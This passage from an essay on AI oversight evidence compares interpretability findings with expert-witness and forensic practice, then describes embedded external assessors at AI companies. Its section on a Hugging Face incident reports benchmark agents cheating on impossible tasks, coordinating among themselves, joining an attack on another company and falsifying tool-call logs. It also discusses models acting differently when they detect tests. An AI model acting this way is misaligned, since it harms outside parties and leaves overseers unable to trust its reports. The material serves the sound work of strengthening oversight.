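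The wording of an internal finding may affect overseers more than the charts beside it. Avoiding jargon might not help much. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that any reference to the brain made an explanation as appealing as technical language did. People could usually pick the better of two explanations, except when only the worse one mentioned neuroscience. "The assistant's deception feature was active" contains hardly any jargon, but an auditor might give it more weight than a plain statement that the assistant's answer was false. Nobody seems to have tested whether talk of features, circuits and "thoughts" has the same appeal as talk of brains.

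A more satisfying explanation doesn't necessarily change a decision. According to the review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, studies like Weisberg's prompted much of the research on how brain evidence affects legal decisions. Michael and colleagues cite a mock trial in which written brain-scan evidence led to more guilty verdicts, though it had less influence when someone questioned its validity. They also cite several studies in which brain images had little or no separate effect on jurors. An overseer might similarly give internal evidence less weight once someone points out its weaknesses, but that person would have to know what they are.

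People also judge neuroscience by whether they agree with the result. In Scurich and Shniderman's *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (2014), participants read about a brain study whose outcome either supported or contradicted what they already believed. They considered the study sound when they agreed with its outcome and criticised it when they did not. If overseers do this too, a regulator who already distrusts a company may accept a deception finding too readily, and the company's board may dismiss it.

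### Five ways to misread one finding

Suppose a developer reports that a feature labelled "discouraging a claim" fired in 3 per cent of conversations with its refund assistant. The measurement is accurate, but an overseer could misread it in at least five ways. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Misreading | What an overseer might write | A corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the label as a fact | "The assistant discouraged claims in 3 per cent of conversations." | "A feature that a labelling model named 'discouraging a claim' fired in 3 per cent of conversations. Staff read 100 of these and found discouragement in 40." |
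| Taking a correlation as a cause | "The feature makes the assistant refuse valid claims." | "The assistant refused more valid claims when the feature fired. Switching the feature off did not change the refusal rate." |
| Reading "represents" as "intends" | "The assistant intends to talk customers out of refunds." | "The feature responds to text about discouraging claims. It also fired when customers complained that shop staff had discouraged them." |
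| Taking one case as a general rule | "The assistant misleads elderly customers." | "The assistant misled one customer aged 78. Nobody has compared how it treats older and younger customers." |
| Taking silence as safety | "The assistant treated customers fairly in the other 97 per cent of conversations." | "The feature did not fire in the other 97 per cent. In 200 conversations where staff knew that the assistant had discouraged a valid claim, it failed to fire in 60." |

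Labels probably cause the most trouble, because the label is often the only part of a finding that an overseer can read without help. In a smaller comparison on 20 of the policy passages, Yoo gave Qwen either raw automatic labels or labels that people had reviewed, along with the text that activated each feature and some caveats. Reports scored 1.25 for grounding with the raw labels and 3.15 with the reviewed ones. A developer could similarly supply a random sample of the conversations in which the feature fired, since the strongest examples alone would make almost any label look right.

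A causal claim can also be true of the model but not of the world. The data scientist who accepted the spike at 38 described it as an influence on income, but being 38 influenced the model's prediction of income, and only because the researchers had altered the data. Similarly, an experiment might show that a feature makes the refund assistant refuse claims without showing that those claims were invalid.

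The difference between "represents" and "intends" can have legal consequences, because the law often treats deliberate deception more severely than a mistake. A model has to represent dishonesty to understand a customer's complaint about a dishonest salesman. To support a claim about intention, researchers would need at least some evidence that the representation appeared before the assistant's answer and helped produce it. Timing was one reason Anthropic's researchers saw no plan to deceive in the rigged-calculator case.

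A single transcript is easy to remember, and the developer usually decides which one to show. An overseer who sees one should ask how many others the analyst read and why this one was chosen.

An analyst who never looked specifically for deception could still report "We found no deceptive features," so an overseer should ask what the analyst searched for and how often the tool misses it.

Several of these mistakes can occur together. "The assistant lied because its deception feature was active" treats a label as a fact and a correlation as a cause, and "lied" also implies intent. Software might catch some of these mistakes before a report reaches an overseer. Lan and colleagues built a tool that asks a language model whether a written account of a circuit gives explicit evidence for each item on a checklist. The tool could flag a missing control, but it checks only the text, so an account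 could pass by describing a control that nobody had run.

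## What expert-witness practice teaches

In court, a lawyer can ask an expert under oath whether anyone ran the control experiment she describes. Judges and jurors usually can't check the science themselves, so courts have tests for which experts a jury may hear and procedures for handling experts who disagree. For decades, these tests and procedures did not stop US forensic scientists from claiming far more than their methods could support. AI overseers can learn at least as much from that failure as from the tests.

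### What an expert has to show

The first US test for admitting expert testimony comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a lie-detector result because the method had not won "general acceptance" among scientists. The National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in a manual for federal judges, likens this test to counting heads. Some states, including New York, still use it.

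In 1993 the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess reliability for themselves. The case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, was about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. The court suggested five factors:

- whether anyone has tested the technique, or could test it;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether there are standards and controls for using it;
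- how widely scientists in the field accept it.

No single factor is decisive, and later rulings added others, such as whether the expert has addressed obvious alternative explanations. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a judge's decision to exclude experts who blamed a man's lung cancer on industrial chemicals. They had relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses, and those conditions were too different from the man's own exposure.

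Under the version of Federal Rule of Evidence 702 in force since December 2023, the party calling an expert must show that it is "more likely than not" that her knowledge will help the jury, that she has sufficient facts, that her methods are reliable, and that her opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case. In Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), Daniel Capra, who drafts for the committee on evidence rules, explains that the rule was amended because many judges had been leaving doubts about an expert's data, or about how she applied her method, for the jury to weigh. The new wording also directs judges to examine the opinion itself, so that they can exclude one that claims more than the method supports.

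### A probe and a circuit before a judge

Suppose a shop's AI assistant wrongly tells a customer that her refund deadline has passed, and she sues the shop, claiming the assistant deceived her. Her expert has trained a probe that is 90 per cent accurate on a test set of honest and dishonest replies, and it flags the reply she received as dishonest. The developer's expert has found a circuit of twelve components that compares the order date with the deadline. He says the circuit misread the date, so the reply was a mistake.

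| Daubert factor | The probe | The circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tested on replies held back from training, though perhaps not on this assistant's conversations | Tested by removing and restoring components, though other circuits might pass the same tests |
| Peer review | Researchers have published many probes, but not this one | Researchers have published the search method, but not this circuit |
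| Error rate | 10 per cent on the test set, unknown in real use | Unknown, because nobody has an answer key for a trained language model |
| Standards | No agreed rules for choosing training texts or a threshold | No agreed rules for choosing a metric, an ablation method or a circuit size |
| General acceptance | Accepted as a way to show what information a model carries, but not as a lie detector | Accepted as a research method, but not as proof that a given circuit is the explanation |

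The probe has a measured error rate, which many forensic methods lacked for decades, but that rate may not apply to the question in dispute. Everyone agrees that the reply was false, but they disagree about whether the assistant deceived the customer or made a mistake. If the test set contained only true honest replies and false dishonest ones, the probe might detect only falsehood, and it would then fire in either case. The expert would need to test it on honest mistakes too. Even if it passed, she could testify only that the activations resembled those from dishonest replies, not that the assistant lied.

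The circuit would be harder to defend, because Mahale found disagreement between analyses. Judges may admit two conflicting expert opinions if each comes from a reliable method, but the developer's expert would have trouble showing that his method was reliable when reasonable changes to it give different answers. He could support his account more easily by correcting the date format in the conversation and running the assistant again. If it then approved the refund, the jury could understand the result without hearing about the circuit.

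### When no expert testifies

Rule 702 covers witnesses, so it does not clearly apply if the shop's technician, who knows nothing about how natural-language readouts work, prints a readout that says "the model misread the date" and hands it to the court. A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's four requirements to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

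The rule is not in force. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published a first version for comment in August 2025 and received mixed responses. In May 2026 it revised the draft but decided to consult technology experts before going further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from the lawyers' advocacy group LCJ, shows that the agenda for an October symposium included whether a rule was needed at all. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

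The revised draft is still a useful guide to what judges might ask. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. The accompanying note suggests that judges consider whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can access the system. The shop's readout would probably fail on these criteria, because nobody has measured how often readouts correctly identify what a model believed.

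If nobody can explain how an AI system reached a result, the note advises judges to treat its method as unreliable in most cases. It makes an exception if an expert describes how the system was trained and validation studies show a low error rate. Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* points out that some machine-learning tools can't be made fully explainable without losing the complexity that makes them useful. The exception would let a court use such a tool if it had a good record. Konrad and colleagues similarly argue that people can approve a system without a mechanistic explanation.

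### How forensic scientists overclaimed

In April 2015 the FBI published the first results of a review of its examiners' testimony on microscopic hair comparison. The review covered 268 trials in which examiners had given hair evidence against the defendant, and found scientifically invalid statements in 257 of them (96 per cent). The testimony was flawed in 33 of the 35 cases in which the defendant was sentenced to death. This doesn't mean that the defendants were innocent, because juries usually had other evidence.

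The examiners erred in three main ways. Some said or implied that the hair could have come from only one person. Some gave a probability, although nobody knew how common the hair's characteristics were. Others cited the number of hairs they had compared in their careers as if that showed they were accurate. A developer makes this last mistake if it defends a readout by saying its staff have used the tool in hundreds of investigations, without saying how often the tool was right.

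In 2009, a National Academies report on forensic science concluded that, apart from DNA analysis, no method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), by the President's science advisers (PCAST), cited an FBI study in which examiners could not tell 80 pairs of hairs apart, but DNA showed that nine of the pairs came from different people.

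PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity that courts had tended to conflate. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate at a known rate. It has validity as applied if the examiner was able to use it properly and did so in the case at hand. A linear probe could be a sound method in general and still give a worthless result because an analyst trained it on the wrong texts. But an analyst's skill and care can't make up for a lack of evidence that the method works.

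Fingerprint comparison passed the first test, but with error rates that PCAST thought would surprise most jurors. PCAST relied mainly on two studies that gave examiners pairs of prints whose origin the organisers knew. In the FBI study, examiners wrongly matched prints in 6 of 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 1 in 600. Allowing for chance, PCAST put the upper limit at 1 in 306. In the Miami-Dade study, there were 42 errors in 995 such comparisons, with an upper limit of 1 in 18. As many as 35 of these errors may have been clerical, and excluding them would lower the limit to 1 in 73. PCAST kept them in the main figure because researchers shouldn't discard errors after seeing them, and because a clerical error could also lead to a wrongful conviction.

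*Reference Guide on Forensic Identification Expertise* (Giannelli, Imwinkelried and Peterson, 2011) covers the best-known fingerprint failure, which followed the Madrid train bombings of 2004. An FBI computer search for a print found on a bag of detonators returned a list of similar prints, one of which belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. FBI examiners declared a match, and he spent two weeks in custody until the Spanish police identified another man. The size of the database was part of the problem, because a search through millions of prints is likely to turn up a very similar one by chance. Similarly, an analyst who searches three million features for something that fired during one disputed conversation will almost certainly find a feature with a suspicious label.

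### Testing the examiners and changing the words

One remedy was to test examiners on cases with known answers. In the FBI fingerprint study, however, the examiners knew they were being tested and may have been more careful than usual. Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has mixed invented cases into its examiners' ordinary work so that they don't know which ones are tests. People who test language models now have the same concern, which they call evaluation awareness.

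Examiners also need protection from information that could sway them. In a 2006 experiment, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier in a real case, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing investigation. Four of the five changed their answer. PCAST wanted examiners to record the details of a crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's. A developer could take a similar precaution by giving its analyst activations from 100 conversations, including the disputed one, without saying which it was. If she can't pick it out, her finding that it looks deceptive is weak evidence.

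A second reform limited how examiners word their conclusions. Justice Department rules bar its examiners from claiming a zero error rate or "a reasonable degree of certainty". The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) advised fingerprint examiners to avoid "match" and "identification" because both suggest that only one person could have left the print. Some judges have set their own limits. In a 2019 murder case in Washington, DC, the judge let a firearms examiner testify only that the defendant's gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case.

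The Justice Department still lets examiners report a "source identification". Capra writes that officials explained to him at four meetings how this differs from a "match", and he never understood. He had also proposed a general rule against overstatement, after finding that forensic experts had overstated in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. The Justice Department opposed it, and some committee members feared endless arguments over whether a word like "definitely" counted as overstatement. The 2023 amendment was the compromise. Under its official note, forensic experts should avoid claims of absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and judges should get an estimate of the error rate where possible.

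Rewording a finding may not, on its own, do much to change how non-experts judge it. Garrett and Mitchell (2013) showed laypeople several versions of an examiner's testimony about a fingerprint. Their estimates of how likely the suspect was to be guilty differed little whether the examiner made a simple statement or claimed near certainty. When the examiner admitted that he could have made an error, they gave the fingerprint less weight. A developer may therefore achieve less by replacing "the model knew" with "the model internally represented" than by reporting how often its tool is wrong.

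### How strong the evidence is

Forensic scientists in Britain and much of Europe now often report a likelihood ratio instead of a match. It compares how probable the evidence $E$ would be under two competing claims:

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

Here $H_1$ might be that the suspect left a bloodstain and $H_2$ that someone else did. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence doesn't help to decide between them. The ratio does not give the probability that the suspect left the stain, which also depends on the other evidence. To get that, someone has to multiply the ratio by the odds before the test:

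$$\text{odds after} = LR \times \text{odds before}$$

Suppose the stain has a partial DNA profile that 1 person in 10,000 shares, and the suspect has it. A match was certain if he left the stain and had a 1 in 10,000 chance if someone else did, so the ratio is 10,000. Jurors may hear "1 in 10,000" and conclude that there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that he is innocent, an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

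The crime happened in a city where half a million other people could have left the stain, and there is no other evidence. Since 1 person in 10,000 has the profile, about 50 of them will share it with the suspect. He is one of about 51 people who fit, so the probability that he did not leave the stain, given the match, is about 98 per cent, even though the probability of a match if he did not leave it is only 0.01 per cent. The formula gives the same answer, since odds of 1 to 500,000 multiplied by 10,000 are 1 to 50. If a witness had already narrowed the field to him and one other person, the same profile would make it nearly certain that the blood was his.

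To help people who find the numbers difficult, forensic scientists translate them into words. NIST's *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors* includes a scale of this kind, and British and Irish forensic laboratories adopted the following one in 2009:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first claim |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Weak or limited |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
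| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

An error rate caps the likelihood ratio. If examiners wrongly declare a match in 1 of 306 comparisons, the ratio for a declared match can't exceed about 306, however rare the ridge pattern is. That counts as "moderately strong" support. At the Miami-Dade limit of 1 in 18, the support is only "moderate". Examiners who told juries that a print could have come from nobody else were claiming stronger support than the highest level on the scale.

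The customer's probe does worse. If it flags 90 per cent of dishonest replies and 10 per cent of honest ones, its likelihood ratio is 9, which is "weak or limited" support. That description is accurate, even though 90 per cent accuracy sounds impressive. If 100 of the assistant's 10,000 replies are dishonest, the probe will flag 90 of them along with 990 honest ones, so only 1 in 12 flagged replies will be dishonest.

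### Whether readers understand the scales

Martire and colleagues (2013) gave 494 people a summary of a theft trial in which an expert expressed a likelihood ratio in numbers or in words, then ran a second experiment with 411 people using the same case. Numbers and words had roughly similar effects, but people changed their minds much less than the likelihood ratio warranted. When the expert said that the evidence weakly supported guilt, people tended to become *less* confident that the defendant was guilty. This "weak evidence effect" was clearest when the expert used words. People may have expected stronger evidence from an expert and counted its absence in the defendant's favour.

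A truthful report on the customer's probe could have the same effect. An auditor who reads that there is "weak support" for deception might become less suspicious than if she had read nothing, even though the finding should make her slightly more suspicious.

Thompson and Newman (2015) gave 541 people DNA or shoeprint evidence of varying strength. Stronger DNA evidence led to more guilty verdicts however the expert described it. For shoeprints, the strength of the evidence affected verdicts only when the expert said how often such a print would match by coincidence. It made no clear difference when the expert used likelihood ratios or their verbal equivalents. Misreadings such as the prosecutor's fallacy were common. The researchers think people's existing beliefs about a type of evidence influence how they interpret the expert's testimony. Most overseers have no settled beliefs about probes,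 so they may react to probe evidence more as people did to shoeprints, though nobody has tested this.

All these participants were members of the public or students, and a bank examiner is probably better with numbers. It would still be sensible to give her the probe's counts ("90 of 1,080 flagged replies were dishonest") alongside any ratio or verbal label.

### Handling experts who disagree

In England and Wales, an expert's duty to help the court in a civil case overrides any obligation to the party paying her. If specialists hold a range of opinions, her report must summarise the range and give reasons for her own view. Under such a rule, the developer's expert would have to mention that other defensible analyses gave different circuits from his twelve-component one. The rule depends on the expert's honesty, but it makes leaving out the alternatives a breach of duty.

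US federal judges can also appoint experts themselves under Rule 706, but they seldom do, partly because they expect the parties to bring their own. In 1996, however, a federal judge appointed a panel of four scientists in the litigation over silicone breast implants. The panel reported two years later that the evidence did not show that implants caused connective tissue diseases, which gave judges hearing thousands of similar claims a common starting point. A regulator could likewise appoint a panel to examine a question that arises in many audits, such as whether readouts can show that a model recognised a test.

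An independent expert can still be wrong. In Mayfield's case, the court appointed an outside fingerprint examiner, who mistakenly agreed with the FBI that the print was Mayfield's. The examiner had no stake in the result, but he used the same method on the same two prints. Similarly, an outside analyst who reruns a developer's probe on the developer's own test set may repeat the developer's mistake.

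Australian courts developed a third procedure, concurrent evidence, in which opposing experts testify together. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, where they differ and why. They then sit side by side while the judge leads a discussion, and they can question each other. English courts also use this procedure. In the refund case, the experts might agree that the reply was false, and that neither the probe nor the circuit has been tested on this kind of conversation. The judge could then ask what test would settle the matter. But a confident speaker can dominate the discussion, and the judge won't hear about an assumption that both experts share.

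### How far the analogy holds

A court usually decides what happened on one occasion, but a regulator deciding whether to allow an assistant has to estimate how often it will mislead people in future, possibly after the developer has updated it. A likelihood ratio for one reply doesn't provide that rate, or reasons to think the rate will still hold next year.

Courts also keep weak evidence from juries because jurors might give it too much weight and can't investigate further. A regulator can, so a likelihood ratio of 9 might be a good reason for her to read the 1,080 flagged conversations, though a poor reason to ban the product. US agencies can generally accept evidence that a court would exclude. If a regulator applied the Daubert factors before opening an inquiry, she would discard useful leads. The factors make more sense later, when she wants to rely on a finding to impose a penalty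 that the company may challenge in court.

Regulators have one advantage over courts weighing fingerprint evidence, which is that an investigator with access to a model can rerun a conversation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time. Nobody can rerun a burglary to see whether the suspect leaves the same print. But a model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem fingerprint examiners don't face. A probe may also need a new error rate for each version of each model, whereas examiners can use one error rate for years because fingerprints work the same way in every case.

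The biggest difference between litigation and AI oversight is that a lawsuit has two sides. Rule 702 works mostly because opponents object, and a judge need not examine an expert's methods if nobody objects. Cross-examination also requires an opponent with their own expert and enough access to find the flaws. A regulator reading a developer's safety file often has neither the expert nor the access, and the developer chose what the file contains.

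Courts sometimes hear only one side, such as when someone seeks an urgent order to freeze a fraudster's bank account before he can empty it. English courts then require the applicant to make "full and frank disclosure", including the facts and arguments that the absent party would have raised, and may cancel the order if the applicant held something back. US lawyers have a similar duty in one-sided hearings. Such hearings are probably a better model for a developer's safety file than an ordinary trial. A developer that reported a clean probe result would also have to report the probes that fired, the labels its staff rejected and the best argument that the tool would have missed the problem.

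## Who produces the evidence and who can check it

Most evidence about the internals of leading models comes from the companies that built them, because they hold the weights and employ many of the people who know how to study the models. These companies decide what to look for, even if they disclose everything they know. They also earn money from selling the models, and a finding of deception could delay a release, draw a regulator's attention or help a customer win a lawsuit.

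A developer can mislead an auditor using only true statements. Suppose a refund assistant deceives customers, and the developer has ten deception probes, each with a 70 per cent chance of firing on the test conversations. If the probes fail independently, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one does not fire. The developer can then write "our probe showed no sign of deception" and leave out the other nine. Real probes often fail on the same conversations, which would lower that figure, but the developer also chooses the layer, the threshold and the version of the model. Mahale's grid of circuit analyses showed how much such choices can change a finding.

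Errors can come to favour the company without anyone intending it. An analyst who gets an alarming result will probably recheck the label, try a second tool and look for an innocent explanation, as Anthropic's researchers did in the rigged-calculator case. After a reassuring result, she may move on to the next task. These rechecks are good practice, but if only alarming results get them, the mistakes that remain will mostly favour the company. Companies do sometimes publish findings against their own interest, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its claim about what Mythos 5 had believed. But an overseer can't tell from a published finding how many others the company left out.

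*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a recent case of selective wording, though it concerns the speed of research rather than a model's internals. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but not yet by a factor of two. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but people who saw only that wording could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

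### Assessors inside the companies

One response is to let outsiders work inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions.

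METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks after the announcement. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learned that the two disagreed, but could not see all the evidence.

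On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations. The organisations can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors published them.

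The four organisations have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, whose researchers have argued that most neurons are readable, will study the models' internals. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes most of the terms of these arrangements, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its own.

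| Assessor | Access relevant to internals | What it may publish | What the company may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, so probably includes internals | Its own risk assessments | Non-public information, though METR can disclose that redactions affected its findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints and monitoring systems, with tools for its own tests | Two reports | Confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
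| METR at OpenAI | Can sample outputs from checkpoints and read training and monitoring records | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, with their raw chains of thought | A report on released models only | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses internals on its own platform | Findings as the work progresses | Confidential information |

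Of the four assessors at OpenAI, only Goodfire has the stated task of analysing model internals, and its results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The other three are supposed to inform the public, but their described access is mostly to outputs, written reasoning and records. Apollo Research and Transluce may still get to examine activations, since Apollo can use checkpoints and Transluce can ask for more access. Under the current terms, though, the assessor best equipped to produce evidence from model internals works mainly for the company being assessed.

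Goodfire also sells interpretability. According to Longterm Wiki, its Ember product lets customers examine and edit features inside models, and Anthropic was among the investors in a $50 million funding round. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire gains if companies believe that reading a model's internals is practical, and it has reason to keep a large customer happy. These incentives don't make its findings wrong, but they should matter more to a regulator than they may to engineers who want to repair a training run, particularly if the finding is that a search of the model's internals turned up nothing.

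Redaction is likely to affect internal evidence more than other kinds. A regulator can often follow a behavioural finding from a prompt and a reply, which the company may be willing to release. To follow a probe result, she would need to know the layer, the training texts, the threshold and the scores on comparison cases, nearly all of which are non-public. A company could redact all of these details and still publish the conclusion. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will see more than the public, but its members may still need someone to explain the results.

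Two other restrictions could affect what readers learn. Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. OpenAI also approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides on its requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's pledge.

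### The Hugging Face investigation

Outsiders had already tried a shorter version of this arrangement after a serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents looking for ways to cheat found they could leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee contracting with METR then spent six days at OpenAI, and in August they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

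The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they requested data from the company. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more, including some duplicates. It chose these with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

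The investigators then checked for gaps by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. An overseer could check an internal finding the same way, by drawing conversations at random from a log that the interpretability team did not compile and checking whether the team had analysed them.

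METR's account of its data and methods describes no examination of activations. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91 pages. METR could not have examined the main model anyway. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on what OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls an internal-only research prototype. METR could not query this model, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either, because after the incident the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

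Locking away a model that had just attacked another company was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out the most useful method from the Mythos 5 investigations, which was restarting the model partway through an incident and changing its input. Internal evidence might still be recoverable. Companies rarely store activations, but anyone with the weights and a complete transcript can recompute them by running the transcript through the model again. A regulator who expected to need this evidence would have to make sure early on that the company kept the weights and the transcript.

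The importance of the missing internals is debatable. Henry argues that investigators needed a source independent of the agents' own records, because some agents had learned to falsify them. METR found falsified tool calls (the logged commands that an agent runs) in about 7 per cent of transcripts. But all the cases it found were small tests, and the agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning. That reasoning showed frankly that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. A probe would have added little evidence about whether they knew they were breaking the rules.

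The model's internals might have helped more to explain how the behaviour arose in training, which OpenAI and METR had put out of scope. The Decoder reports that for such investigations METR wants to be able to run classifiers over the training data, and ideally to retrain models with parts of the data removed.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. They could read only a small part of the transcripts themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages, made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had lied. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits to run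 the model.

METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also allowed it to publish only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though the private version contained more than a hundred.

### Looking inside without taking the weights

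Companies guard their weights closely, since anyone who copies them has the model. An outsider who works on the company's premises and equipment can study activations without taking anything away. The alternative is to send her analysis to the model. In the secure enclave that Seth and Sankarapu propose for their pilot, the process could go like this:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single number in them.
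2. The auditor writes the analysis program, and the developer checks that it doesn't copy the weights.
3. The enclave loads the model, confirms the hash and runs the program.
4. The auditor receives the agreed results, with a signed record of which program ran on which weights.

The auditor has to accept limits on what leaves the enclave, because activations can be used to calculate the model's weights. Many steps in a language model multiply a list of numbers $x$ by a grid of weights $W$ to produce another list, $y = Wx$. If both lists have 5,000 numbers, the grid has 25 million weights. An auditor who could remove 5,000 suitable pairs of $x$ and $y$ from the enclave could solve for every weight exactly, then do the same for the next grid. A developer would therefore probably release a probe's scores but not unlimited raw activations.

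That restriction works well for checking a claim that both sides have defined in advance, such as a probe's accuracy on a fixed set of texts, but poorly for exploration. An analyst has to read many examples and follow up on whatever looks odd to discover that a "fraud/deception" feature also fires on harmless roleplay, and this is much easier on site.

A model's hash can show that two teams tested the same model, or that a developer has changed the model since the last audit. But it doesn't show that customers are using that model unless someone also checks the hash on the servers that serve them.

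### How auditors rely on experts

Even with full access, most overseers couldn't judge whether an analyst had trained a probe properly. Financial auditors have long had this problem. An insurer's auditor has to decide whether the company has set aside enough money for future claims, and she usually needs an actuary for that. International Standard on Auditing 620 governs how she may use the work of an expert she brings in. She remains solely responsible for her opinion, so she can't defend a bad audit by saying the actuary was wrong.

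The auditor must first evaluate whether the expert is objective and has the necessary competence and capabilities. She must also understand enough of the field to set the task and assess the result. Once the work is done, she must judge whether the conclusions are reasonable and fit her other evidence, whether the main assumptions and methods make sense, and whether the important data are relevant, complete and accurate. If the work is inadequate, she must get the expert to do more or carry out other checks herself.

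An actuary whom the insurer employs to prepare its accounts is a "management's expert" and falls under a different standard, ISA 500. That standard also requires the auditor to consider the expert's competence and objectivity before relying on the work. A developer's interpretability team is in the same position as this actuary, and Goodfire at OpenAI seems closer to that position than to that of an expert working for an auditor.

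Suppose the developer of a refund assistant sends an auditor a report. The developer used a feature labelled "discouraging a claim" to conclude that the assistant discourages valid claims in only 0.1 per cent of conversations. The auditor can't check the feature, but she can apply the standard's tests.

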